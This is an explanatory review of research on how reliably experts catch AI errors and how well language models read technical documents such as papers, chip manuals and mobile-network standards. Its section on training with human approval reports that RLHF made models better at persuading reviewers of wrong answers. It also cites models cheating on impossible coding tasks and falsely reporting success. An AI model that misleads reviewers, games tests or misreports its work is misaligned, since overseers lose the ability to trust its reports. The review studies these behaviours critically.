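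All ten participants noticed without prompting that the system had misread something in their papers. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, and only because the mistake was in the participant's own name. With the checklist, eight more found such errors according to the paper's table, although the text lists only five. Researchers know what their own papers argue, so they notice a misreading, but they have no reason to remember the page numbers and don't think to check them until asked.

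The checklist always came second, so some of these discoveries may be due to the extra reading. The study also had no planted errors, so it can't show how many mistakes both passes missed. It does help explain why years of experience poorly predict what a reviewer will catch. Similarly, senior researchers in *DeepFact*'s pilot were often less attentive to fine detail than PhD students.

Larger pieces of work need a different standard. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of human work.

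The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of newer versions of both models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to benchmarks often being limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

A research article can bury its main result without containing a false sentence, so checking it line by line wouldn't catch that failure. Epoch's staff could catch it because they know what the article is for and what they would accept from a colleague. But there is no answer key for a good article, and people grading software that might do their own jobs may not be entirely neutral, so the scores are best read as an informed employer's judgment.

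### Training models on approval

The errors in the tests so far have been either accidental or planted. Developers also train models partly on human approval, and the worry is that this could change the kind of errors that remain.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they liked. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers miss. Training discourages answers with obvious mistakes because reviewers rate them low, but it rewards an answer with an unnoticed mistake as if it were correct. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the reasoning applies to any subject.

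Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain an obvious error and 50 a subtle one. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with subtle ones. Training on their verdicts then corrects 40 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 55 |
| Share of wrong answers that reviewers approve | 50% | 75% |
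| Amount by which approval multiplies the odds of correctness | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Approval has become a weaker signal, but the approved answers are slightly more reliable because the model makes fewer mistakes overall. Training that removes visible errors could make approved answers less reliable only if it also taught the model to make new errors that look right or to present its old ones more convincingly.

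*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on programming problems and questions about long passages. The training made the models better at persuading people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The training was not intended to make the models deceptive, and a technique that catches deliberately planted deception did not detect the change.

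The reviewers in that experiment had three to ten minutes per answer, far less than it can take to check a difficult claim in *DeepFact*. The result is strong evidence about hurried reviewers, but weaker evidence about specialists who have the manual and several hours to check. The experiment also used models from 2024.

*DeepFact* provides some evidence on the other side. Its checkers were commercial language models that gave fluent reasons for their verdicts, yet when they wrongly objected to specialists' correct judgments of hidden claims in the first audit, the specialists held firm in 19 of 23 cases. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Anyone who can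 run the code can expose a false report of success without specialist training, just as a software maintainer can test a reported bug.

Developers can also reward a model for passing such a test, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. This works for a timer value or a reactor volume, but not for judging which of several findings matters most, where human opinion may be the only measure available. The argument is therefore most serious for work like Epoch's articles.

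The false sentences planted in *DeepFact* and the altered scores in *EduPanel* had not been shaped by training that rewards a model for getting answers past a reviewer. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the mistakes a model still makes after such training will be harder to spot, and specialists will miss more of them than the catch rates for planted errors suggest.

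## Concepts defined correctly and then misapplied

To find out whether a new colleague understands a protocol, a senior engineer asks him a few well-chosen questions and, if the answers are right, trusts the rest of what he says about it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. A language model may misunderstand them in other ways, in which case correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding.

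### Keystone questions

Their argument treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that make a poem a haiku. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f∗, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might hold.

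A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, with this property:

every f in F_h other than f∗ has f(x) ≠ f∗(x) for at least one x in S

Any person who misunderstands a concept gets at least one keystone question wrong. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from f∗ somewhere else. Each string that such a model gets wrong is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

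Suppose a protocol's timeout starts at 1 second, doubles after each lost message and never exceeds 60 seconds. Suppose also that engineers who get this wrong always either think the timeout grows by one second each time or forget the limit. The single question "What is the timeout after seven losses in a row?" is then a keystone. The right answer is 60 seconds, but engineers who add a second each time will answer 8, and those who forget the limit will answer 128.

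A model might also answer 60. But if the tester changes the starting value to 3 seconds and asks for the timeout after two losses, the model might answer 4 seconds, as if nothing had changed, instead of 12. No engineer in this example would make that mistake, so the senior engineer has no reason to test for it.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. It would be enough for every misunderstanding a model can have to be one that people can also have, even if people have others. If models can have even one misunderstanding that people don't have and that gives the right answers to the keystone, passing it no longer proves that they understand the concept.

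In terms of likelihood ratios, a person who doesn't understand a concept never passes a keystone, so a pass proves that the person understands. For a model, the chance of passing without understanding is unknown until somebody measures it. An expert who questions a model the way they would question a colleague assumes that this chance is zero because it is zero for people.

The definition is also strict, since a single wrong answer anywhere in X means f differs from f∗. Few people would meet that standard even for haiku, because people sometimes miscount syllables. How common potemkins are therefore matters more than whether they exist.

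### Seven models and 32 concepts

The team used definitions to test understanding, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

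The models then had to use the concepts by deciding whether an example fitted a concept, writing examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples to make them fit or stop fitting. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". In response to a separate question, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

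Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a different scale from the others. A model that guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the team doubled the error rate for classifying to make 1 the score of a coin flip. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly. (The published version prints 0.44, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

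Only the classifying rates had been doubled, and the models failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves the rates for all three tasks and suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. This table gives plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

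| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

None of these subjects is engineering, which limits how far the results apply to chip manuals. Game theory comes closest, because its concepts have exact definitions and software could mark the generated and edited examples. The models were best at recognising its concepts and worst at producing examples of them. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so it largely determines the overall rate for editing.

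Some of the failures in generating may have little to do with the concepts. The prompts added conditions, such as a specific probability with which a player must choose an action, and a model that understands equilibrium can still get the arithmetic wrong. One condition looks impossible as printed. It requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players, but in a symmetric game each payoff available to one player is also available to the other. That condition affects only one concept in nine, so it can't explain a failure rate of 71%.

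The psychological biases have the opposite problem, because the right answers are debatable. The models had to decide whether people posting on the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed biases such as "naive cynicism", and the team took the majority verdict of three psychologists as correct. Some of the 35% may be reasonable disagreement. When the models wrote their own examples of biases, the psychologists accepted about five out of six.

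A careful examiner might ask for more than a definition, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a harder keystone with up to four added classification questions. They counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call this gain modest, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 39% of the time. A few application questions therefore improve the test considerably, but they don't make it conclusive.

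### Models marking their own answers

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or no consistent idea. To find out which, the team asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own items fitted the concept.

GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of the items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 31%, where guessing would give 50%. On game theory, Claude did slightly worse than guessing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were mostly much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself on about 1.5% of items and DeepSeek-R1 on about 2%. (The published scores are again double these.)

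A second, more general procedure starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answers one correctly, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, then marks the answers as correct or incorrect. In one case a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

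On average, the marks differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. The paper doubles this to 0.62 and calls it a lower bound, because a model that rejects its own answer must have been wrong either when it answered or when it marked, and any errors it overlooks would only add to the total. That reasoning supports a bound of 31%, since doubling only changes the scale.

Even 31% may overstate how often the models misunderstood the concepts. The marker was told to accept only answers whose reasoning was completely correct, so it could reject a right answer over a detail in the explanation. A model that failed to insert a real error would also produce a mismatch. The blog post calls it odd that o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, still had a mismatch rate of 33% here. A model that reasons for longer may find more to object to, but the published totals are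 not enough to tell. The results of the first procedure are easier to interpret and suggest that self-contradiction was already much rarer in the reasoning models of early 2025.

### People who can't apply what they can define

The blog post mainly objects that people also learn definitions they can't use, as when students memorise them for exams. That would make a definition a poor keystone even for humans. This is surely true to some extent, but the post gives no measurements, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test a human comparison group on the tasks. Instead, they give examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make.

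*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people also attempted the original version of each task, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. In one task, which was to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four left out a letter or added one.

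The people who answered incorrectly presumably all knew what a capital letter is, yet by the formal definition their answers are as much a failure to apply a concept as GPT-4o's rhyme. People evidently make slips, so counting every wrong answer as a misunderstanding would make people seem to misunderstand many concepts too. Showing that models differ from people requires comparing which questions each gets wrong.

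Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task and found a negative correlation (−0.64). The people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' worst tasks, but the people found them easy. This supports the premise that F_l differs from F_h, since an expert who judges a model's likely weaknesses by a colleague's will expect errors on the wrong tasks.

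The comparison is biased, however, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of several older models had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting a bunch of overlapping keys, rather than from misunderstanding a concept.

### The same question in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* also tests consistency. It has 136 families of tasks, each with an original prompt and three variants that change names or details but need the same skill. Each model answered every prompt six times. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would give 16 correct answers out of 16 in a family, four for each prompt.

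The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The chance of 16 correct answers averaged 86%, and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Despite that drop, the models mostly gave consistent answers to the same prompt. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. If a model always repeated its answer to the same prompt, and had a 97% chance of being right on each of the four versions, the figure would be 89%. The actual figure is much closer to 89%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it was right on all four tries at the same prompt 97.5% of the time, so when it got a prompt wrong, it usually got it wrong on every try.

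The failures also tended to affect only one version of a task. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one prompt with failures, while the model solved the other three on all six tries. A tester who asked only one of those three would have seen no failures, even after repeating it, but might have found the problem by changing a detail.

In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the testers had changed. These errors are especially relevant to technical documents. A model would make the same kind of error if it described how a chip's watchdog usually works when the manual it was given specified something else.

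These results don't establish that people are more reliable. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original prompts kept after selection. If their errors were independent, a person answering four versions once each would get all four right 68% of the time. The actual figure is unknown because nobody tested people on the variants or had them repeat a task. On text alone, the nine best models had an 83% to 97% chance of getting all 16 answers right.

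### Newer models with a rule to apply

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the potemkin experiment for newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They then added five tests of the same rule. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs followed it, create a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

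On 400 public puzzles, the five models produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five added tests only 21% to 58% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, so part of the drop is expected. Beger and colleagues therefore looked at public puzzles for which a model had written a correct program and then gave a wrong answer on another test. In about 79% of these cases the answer contradicted the model's program, so a mistaken program can't explain most of the errors. The figure doesn't measure how common such errors are, because a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program.

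Each test also ran in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time. A model that found the rule while writing the program may have missed it while judging the pairs. Ordinary unreliability accounts for much of the effect. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had at first passed every test, asking five different kinds of question exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind of question five times exposed a failure in 20.2%.

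*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) separates finding a rule from applying it. It tested 16 openly available models on visual concepts, with text descriptions replacing the images in part of the test. When the researchers stated the rule, all but one model scored at least 0.98 out of 1. When the models had to infer the rule from examples, ten scored between 0.46 and 0.69, even with the correct descriptions.

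This is good evidence that language models don't have a general inability to apply what they can state. It is also fairly reassuring about their use of technical documents, which usually state their rules. But a rule about a few visual features is much shorter than a mobile-network standard, where one condition may depend on exceptions hundreds of pages away.

### Seventeen million lines

The strongest evidence that a model can apply concepts correctly at length comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to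 keep rechecking their work by hand.

Lean's checker rejects any step that applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold or uses a definition in a way it doesn't allow, however fluent the wording. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independently written programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations on which the results depend.

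Somebody still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But that statement is short and belongs to Lean's shared library, and specialists had already vetted it without having to judge Claude or its explanations.

The proof is an unusually good example of comprehension as defined here. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude couldn't have copied the proof, and a model that could only recite definitions couldn't have helped build it.

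However, the proof contains only steps that passed, so it doesn't show how many failed. A writer who made one uncorrected mistake per thousand declarations would have left nearly 1,500 in a proof of this size. Anyone writing Lean can run the checker and fix what it rejects, so the proof is the product of the model and the checker together. Alpöge also contributed, working with Claude for months according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model gets right on its first attempt, which is what an engineer sees when she asks it a question.

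If a person had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, we could infer that they can do almost any elementary task with numbers and symbols. That inference fails for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an 83% chance of getting all 16 answers right on elementary arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks, without tools. Kelly and colleagues had chosen tasks that models tend to get wrong, but a mathematician of that standard would probably find them trivial, apart from the occasional slip.

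Engineers could use the same kind of checker if they first translated a specification into a formal language. The checker would catch a wrong conclusion about a timer, but not a timer value they had miscopied from the manual.

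## Reading chip manuals and mobile-network standards

Few chip manuals or network standards are written in a language that a program like Lean's checker can process. Engineers read them as prose, tables and diagrams, and a model has to do the same. But testers can plant an error in the document and ask the model whether anything is wrong.

*SpecRead* (Huang and Liu, 2026) applies this method to ten hardware blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project. The blocks include timers, serial ports and encryption circuits. SpecRead tests only reading, whereas most hardware tests require a model to write circuit code and then check whether the code works. If the code fails, the model may have misread the manual, or it may have read it correctly and made a programming mistake.

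### Planted contradictions and sound passages

Of SpecRead's 383 questions, 58 ask for a fact stated in an excerpt, such as a register's value after a reset, and 58 require the model to combine statements from different sections. The other 267 contain a planted error.

In 171 of those, a script made one change to a real passage. It altered a number, reversed a rule, made a cross-reference conflict with the text, or removed a condition. The model has to find the contradiction or reply that there is none. One altered passage on encryption gives "9/11/12 rounds", which conflicts with the 12, 14 and 16 clock cycles it gives elsewhere.

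The remaining 96 combine a genuine passage with altered circuit code. Huang and Liu ran the original and the altered code in a simulator, and kept an alteration only if it changed the circuit's output. One alteration swaps a watchdog timer's "bark" threshold, at which it warns the software, with its "bite" threshold, at which it resets the chip. The manual defines each threshold separately, so a reader needs both definitions to notice the swap.

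The simulation proves that the circuit behaves differently, but not that the new behaviour breaks a rule in the manual, so the first author cited the broken rule for each item. Nobody else reviewed all 96 citations, and a later check of a few doubtful items found one where the cited rule didn't cover the changed behaviour.

SpecRead also has two sets of 41 control items. The first contains correct passages that look suspicious, such as a description of a register that clears itself when software reads it. The second contains passages paired with unaltered code.

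### A model that flagged almost everything

Huang and Liu tested one model, Ministral-3B, which has about three billion parameters and comes from the French company Mistral.

| Material | Altered items flagged | Sound items flagged | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual text | 171 of 171 | 21 of 41 | 90.1% | 74.4% |
| Circuit code | 95 of 96 | 41 of 41 | 69.3% | 49.5% |

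The model caught 266 of 267 planted errors, but it also flagged errors in half of the correct passages and in every piece of correct code. An engineer who saw only its results on the altered items would probably overestimate how well it reads manuals.

Plain accuracy partly hides this because, as in *DeepFact*, most of the items are faulty. Balanced accuracy gives altered and sound items equal weight:

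balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of altered items flagged + share of sound items passed)

The model's balanced accuracy is 74.4% on manual text, or ½ × (171/171 + 20/41), and 49.5% on circuit code, or ½ × (95/96 + 0/41). A program that always gave the same verdict would score 50%, so the model's verdicts on code were no better than a fixed answer.

The model's verdicts on text did carry some information. A flag multiplied the odds of a real contradiction by 1 / 0.512, or about 1.95. If an engineer used the model on 1,000 passages, 50 of which contained a contradiction, then at these rates it would flag all 50 along with about 487 sound passages, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. The model called passages consistent less often, but that verdict was more useful, since all 20 passages it called consistent were sound.

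The model also had to cite the location of the problem, and by the strict scoring rule it did so correctly for 63 of the 96 altered pieces of code and 82 of the 171 altered passages. So it could often pick out the most suspicious line, but in circuit code it couldn't tell whether that line was wrong, which a reviewer who checked only its correct citations would miss.

Why the model flagged so much is unclear. In an earlier trial with 30 questions, the same model missed most of the planted contradictions. Huang and Liu attribute the change to harder control items and to the format of the circuit questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model saw one question at a time, so harder controls wouldn't make it flag more of the altered passages. Even when they told it that the code "may be fully compliant", it flagged all 41 sound examples.

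The result for a three-billion-parameter model does not show how a frontier model would do, and Huang and Liu do not claim that it does. They did not test any larger model on the full set, and they did not test any people.

### With and without the document

A model may also answer from its memory of a public manual. Testers can check for this by asking the same question without the excerpt.

Huang and Liu tested a model on 60 questions with and without the source passages, and the number of correct answers fell from 22 to 3 when the passages were removed. However, 40 of the questions are about errors planted in the passages, which nobody could find without seeing the text. On the other 20, the score fell from 10 to 3. Two of those three correct answers came from questions that gave the answer away, and the third was a multiple-choice guess. The model was therefore relying mostly on the passages,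 although it got half of these 20 questions wrong even with the text.

In another variation, the model first copied the rules in the excerpt into a numbered table and then answered from the table alone. It got 14 of the 60 right, down from 22. The tables that the authors spot-checked matched the excerpts, including the altered numbers. The losses came when the model answered from the tables, partly because strict marking penalised paraphrases, but also because it failed to combine the rules it had copied.

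Larger models show a much bigger difference between answering from memory and answering with the source in front of them. For *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile-network standards. They tested 15 models, first with only the table's number and the document's title, and then with the table itself. Each model answered each question 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted.

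| Model | From memory | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on telecoms documents | 58.0% | 65.0% |

The last two rows are the most instructive. After extra training on telecoms documents, including some of the tables in the test, a small model beat every general model at answering from memory, so an expert who tested the models without giving them the document would have ranked it first. But seeing the table raised its score by only seven points, and most of the general models overtook it when they could see the table too.

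The 92% is inflated because Ezzakri and colleagues built the test with help from language models. They kept an easier question only if a model could answer it from the table in at least three of four tries, which removed many that are hard for models to read. On the half of the test they class as difficult, where the answer takes several steps, Qwen3-32B scored 86.4%.

### Clauses, references and releases

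The tables come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the group of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Its documents consist of numbered clauses, and to avoid repetition a clause often refers to another for a definition or condition. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reference may lead to a clause in the same document or another one, a whole specification, or a figure. For example, a feature defined in specification 38.211 may work only under conditions given in 38.214.

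The standards also change. 3GPP publishes them in numbered releases, and a statement that is true of Release 17 may be false of Release 18. Kumar and colleagues report that general models often mix releases together. The resulting claim can be ungrounded even though every part of it was once correct.

Mobile-network standards state what a network must do but not why. The reasons are in separate documents called change requests, in which engineers propose an amendment and explain what would go wrong without it.

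### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known telecoms test, *TeleQnA* (Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues, 2023), lacks much of this structure. The researchers collected about 25,000 pages of standards, research papers and other material. GPT-3.5 wrote multiple-choice questions from short segments, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 answered each question with the segment available. The researchers discarded any question the second copy got wrong. Telecoms experts then checked the rest, and the final set has 10,000 questions.

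GPT-4 answered about 87% of the terminology questions correctly but did worse on those about the standards. Maatouk and colleagues concluded that models could rival working professionals in telecoms knowledge.

A model can pass many of these questions without understanding any particular standard. Each question has to make sense on its own, so it rarely depends on a condition in another document. A model can also rule out options that don't fit networks in general. Terminology questions require little more than recalling a definition, which is weak evidence of understanding. The ordinary multiple-choice questions from Kumar and colleagues have a similar gap, because their software rejects any clause with too many references. Kumar and colleagues wrote a separate set of 2,000 questions that link clauses from different documents.

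Scores from newer models suggest that TeleQnA misses abilities that engineers need. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for many models on seven telecoms tests. On TeleQnA, Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, scored 77.3% and GPT-5 scored 83.8%. On a test of diagnosing faults from network measurements, Llama scored 18% and GPT-5 scored 78%.

The paper also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.2% on TeleQnA and 48.0% on *TeleTables*, and GPT-5 at 83.8% and 37.0%. The *TeleTables* scores look like answers from memory, because GPT-OSS-120B scores 30.0% in the same list and over 90% when given the table. Wang and colleagues report 88.0% on *TeleTables* for their own model, but its lead over GPT-5 is not evidence of better comprehension, because they used an easier version of the test, on which their starting model already scored 84.9%.

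In one example, a general association clearly overrode the details. The model had to name the 3GPP working group responsible for a piece of text. The text contained the words "authenticate" and "authorize", and the untrained model chose the security group every time, although other terms pointed to the architecture group, which was the right answer. Its explanations differed in wording but all made the same mistake.

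Wang and colleagues gave stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, questions of this kind along with the correct answers, and asked for the reasoning. At least one attempt passed the researchers' automatic checks for only about half of the questions. When the researchers supplied the missing fact about the standards, every question got at least one valid explanation. This suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of 3GPP, though one success among several attempts is a lenient measure.

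### Finding the right clause

Engineers usually connect a model to a search program that picks out passages for it to read. Ordinary search looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so it works badly when the condition that decides the answer is in a clause that uses different words and is connected to the topic only by a reference.

In *DeepSpecs*, Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows references between clauses. It runs a standard search, finds phrases such as "See clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214" in the results, fetches those clauses, and follows their references too. A second part compares successive versions of each clause and looks up the change requests.

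To test the first part, they collected 903 references from ten specifications. A language model picked out those a reader would need, and experts validated its choices. An ordinary telecoms search system found 23% of the needed clauses, while *DeepSpecs* found 71%. The test favours a system designed to follow references, but it still shows how much the ordinary method leaves out.

Better retrieval improved the answers less than these figures might suggest. The test used 573 questions from a practitioners' forum and an educational site, and a language model judged each answer against one that GPT-4o had given without documents. GPT-4o won 62.5% of the comparisons with ordinary search and 68.1% with *DeepSpecs*. GPT-4.1 won 87.2% without any documents. Either a stronger model can answer many of these questions from memory, or the judge preferred its answers because they were almost 50% longer.

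Questions about why a standard had changed were harder to answer from memory. Manvattira and colleagues wrote 350 such questions from change requests and marked the answers out of five. GPT-4o averaged 2.26 without documents, 2.48 with ordinary search and 3.05 with *DeepSpecs*. The *DeepSpecs* database covered the collection of change requests they had used to write the questions, but the answers still lost about two marks in five. It isn't clear from the scores whether the search failed to find the relevant document or the model misread it.

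### From knowing about a fault to repairing it

In *TeleCom-Bench*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare language models' knowledge with their performance on practical tasks. The researchers work for ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, and could use its product manuals and records from live networks. Their 22,678 test items include questions on theory and products, as well as tasks from six stages of an engineer's work, from interpreting a request to writing the repair for a fault. They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but newer models have since overtaken all eight.

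| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms theory | 51.8% | 71.0% |
| Recognising what a request is about | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Choosing and calling a software tool | 45.5% | 94.1% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a fault | 26.6% | 71.5% |
| Writing the repair | 4.7% | 30.7% |

All eight models did worse at repairing faults than at diagnosing them, and the average repair score was 14%. Qwen3-235B was the best at diagnosis and the worst at repair. Xiao and colleagues call a gap of more than 50 percentage points between diagnosis and repair an "Execution Wall" and describe it as universal, but only two of the eight models had a gap that large.

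Different scoring methods may explain some of the gap. Theory questions allow partial credit, while a repair has to match the reference answer exactly. The reference answers came from software agents working on live networks, and the team kept only those whose actions measurably improved service. This is good evidence that the reference repairs work, but other repairs might also have worked, and two engineers might well take the same steps in a different order.

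Exact matching doesn't explain every failure. For one base-station alarm, the paper shows how seven models responded when given the same list of 23 permitted tools. Some ignored the list and gave general advice in prose, while others misused the tools or invented commands. An engineer could find the general advice sensible, but the software that repairs the network couldn't run it.

### Software proposals and engineering drawings

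The tests so far treat the specification as correct apart from any planted errors. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead asked agents to find what was wrong with real design proposals for software such as Linux, Kubernetes and Python. The agents could search the project's code and its earlier proposals. The answer key contains 1,726 points across 58 proposals, taken from the public discussions in which maintainers had reviewed them.

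One proposal for Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of computers, dealt with jobs that can start only when all their parts have a processor. It assigned processors to the parts one at a time and held each processor until the rest of the parts were ready. If two jobs need four processors each and the cluster has only four, each job may get two and wait for the two held by the other, so neither starts until a time limit runs out. A reader has to work this out from the rules, because the proposal doesn't state it.

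The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1. Collectively, the agents missed 35.6% of the reviewers' points. They were worst at noticing omissions, which made up 58% of the problems the reviewers raised. On average, an agent caught 22.8% of these omissions.

These scores don't measure how an agent compares with a single expert. Discussions had 15 participants on average, and a score of 1 would mean matching everything they agreed on. Hamblin and colleagues didn't test an expert working alone, who would surely have missed some of it too. They also gave no credit for sound criticisms that the reviewers hadn't made.

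Engineering drawings are specifications too, since they set dimensions, materials and connections. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 377 questions about 107 large mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. Answers had to include every necessary detail. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 11 models, at 52.7%, and all 11 scored lower when the evidence was more spread out across the sheet.

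### Retrieval, vision and answer format

A model can fail any of these tests for reasons other than poor comprehension. It may never have received the right clause, may have been unable to make out small text, or may have given a good answer in the wrong format. The reason matters when judging what the model understands, though it may not matter to an engineer deciding whether to rely on the whole system.

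The objection is strongest for retrieval. GPT-OSS-120B's score more than doubled when it received the right table, so most of its failures came from lacking that table. Those failures still matter to users, but they don't show that the model can't read the standard.

Models fail on drawings partly because they don't see them clearly. When Li and colleagues gave four models four enlarged, overlapping sections along with the whole sheet, average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3%, which eliminated about a fifth of the errors. They had attributed only 12% of a sample of failures to misreading local text or symbols. Nearly half were mistakes about how parts connect or correspond, though some of those may have started with a line the model couldn't see clearly.

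Answer format is a serious problem for the repairs in *TeleCom-Bench* but a small one for simple factual questions in SpecRead. When Huang and Liu relaxed the matching rule for these questions, only 4 of 94 verdicts changed.

None of the three explains Ministral-3B's verdicts on sound circuit code. The prompt included the code and the relevant passage as text, and offered "no contradiction" as a reply. The model could give that reply, since it had done so for 20 sound passages of manual text. This is the clearest evidence of misreading in any of these studies, but it comes from the weakest kind of model. The tests of stronger models have less certain answer keys or depend on vision. Huang and Liu have published their questions and the script that plants contradictions, so anyone with access to a frontier model could run the same test on it with new errors.

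## Security reports about curl from 2025 to late 2026

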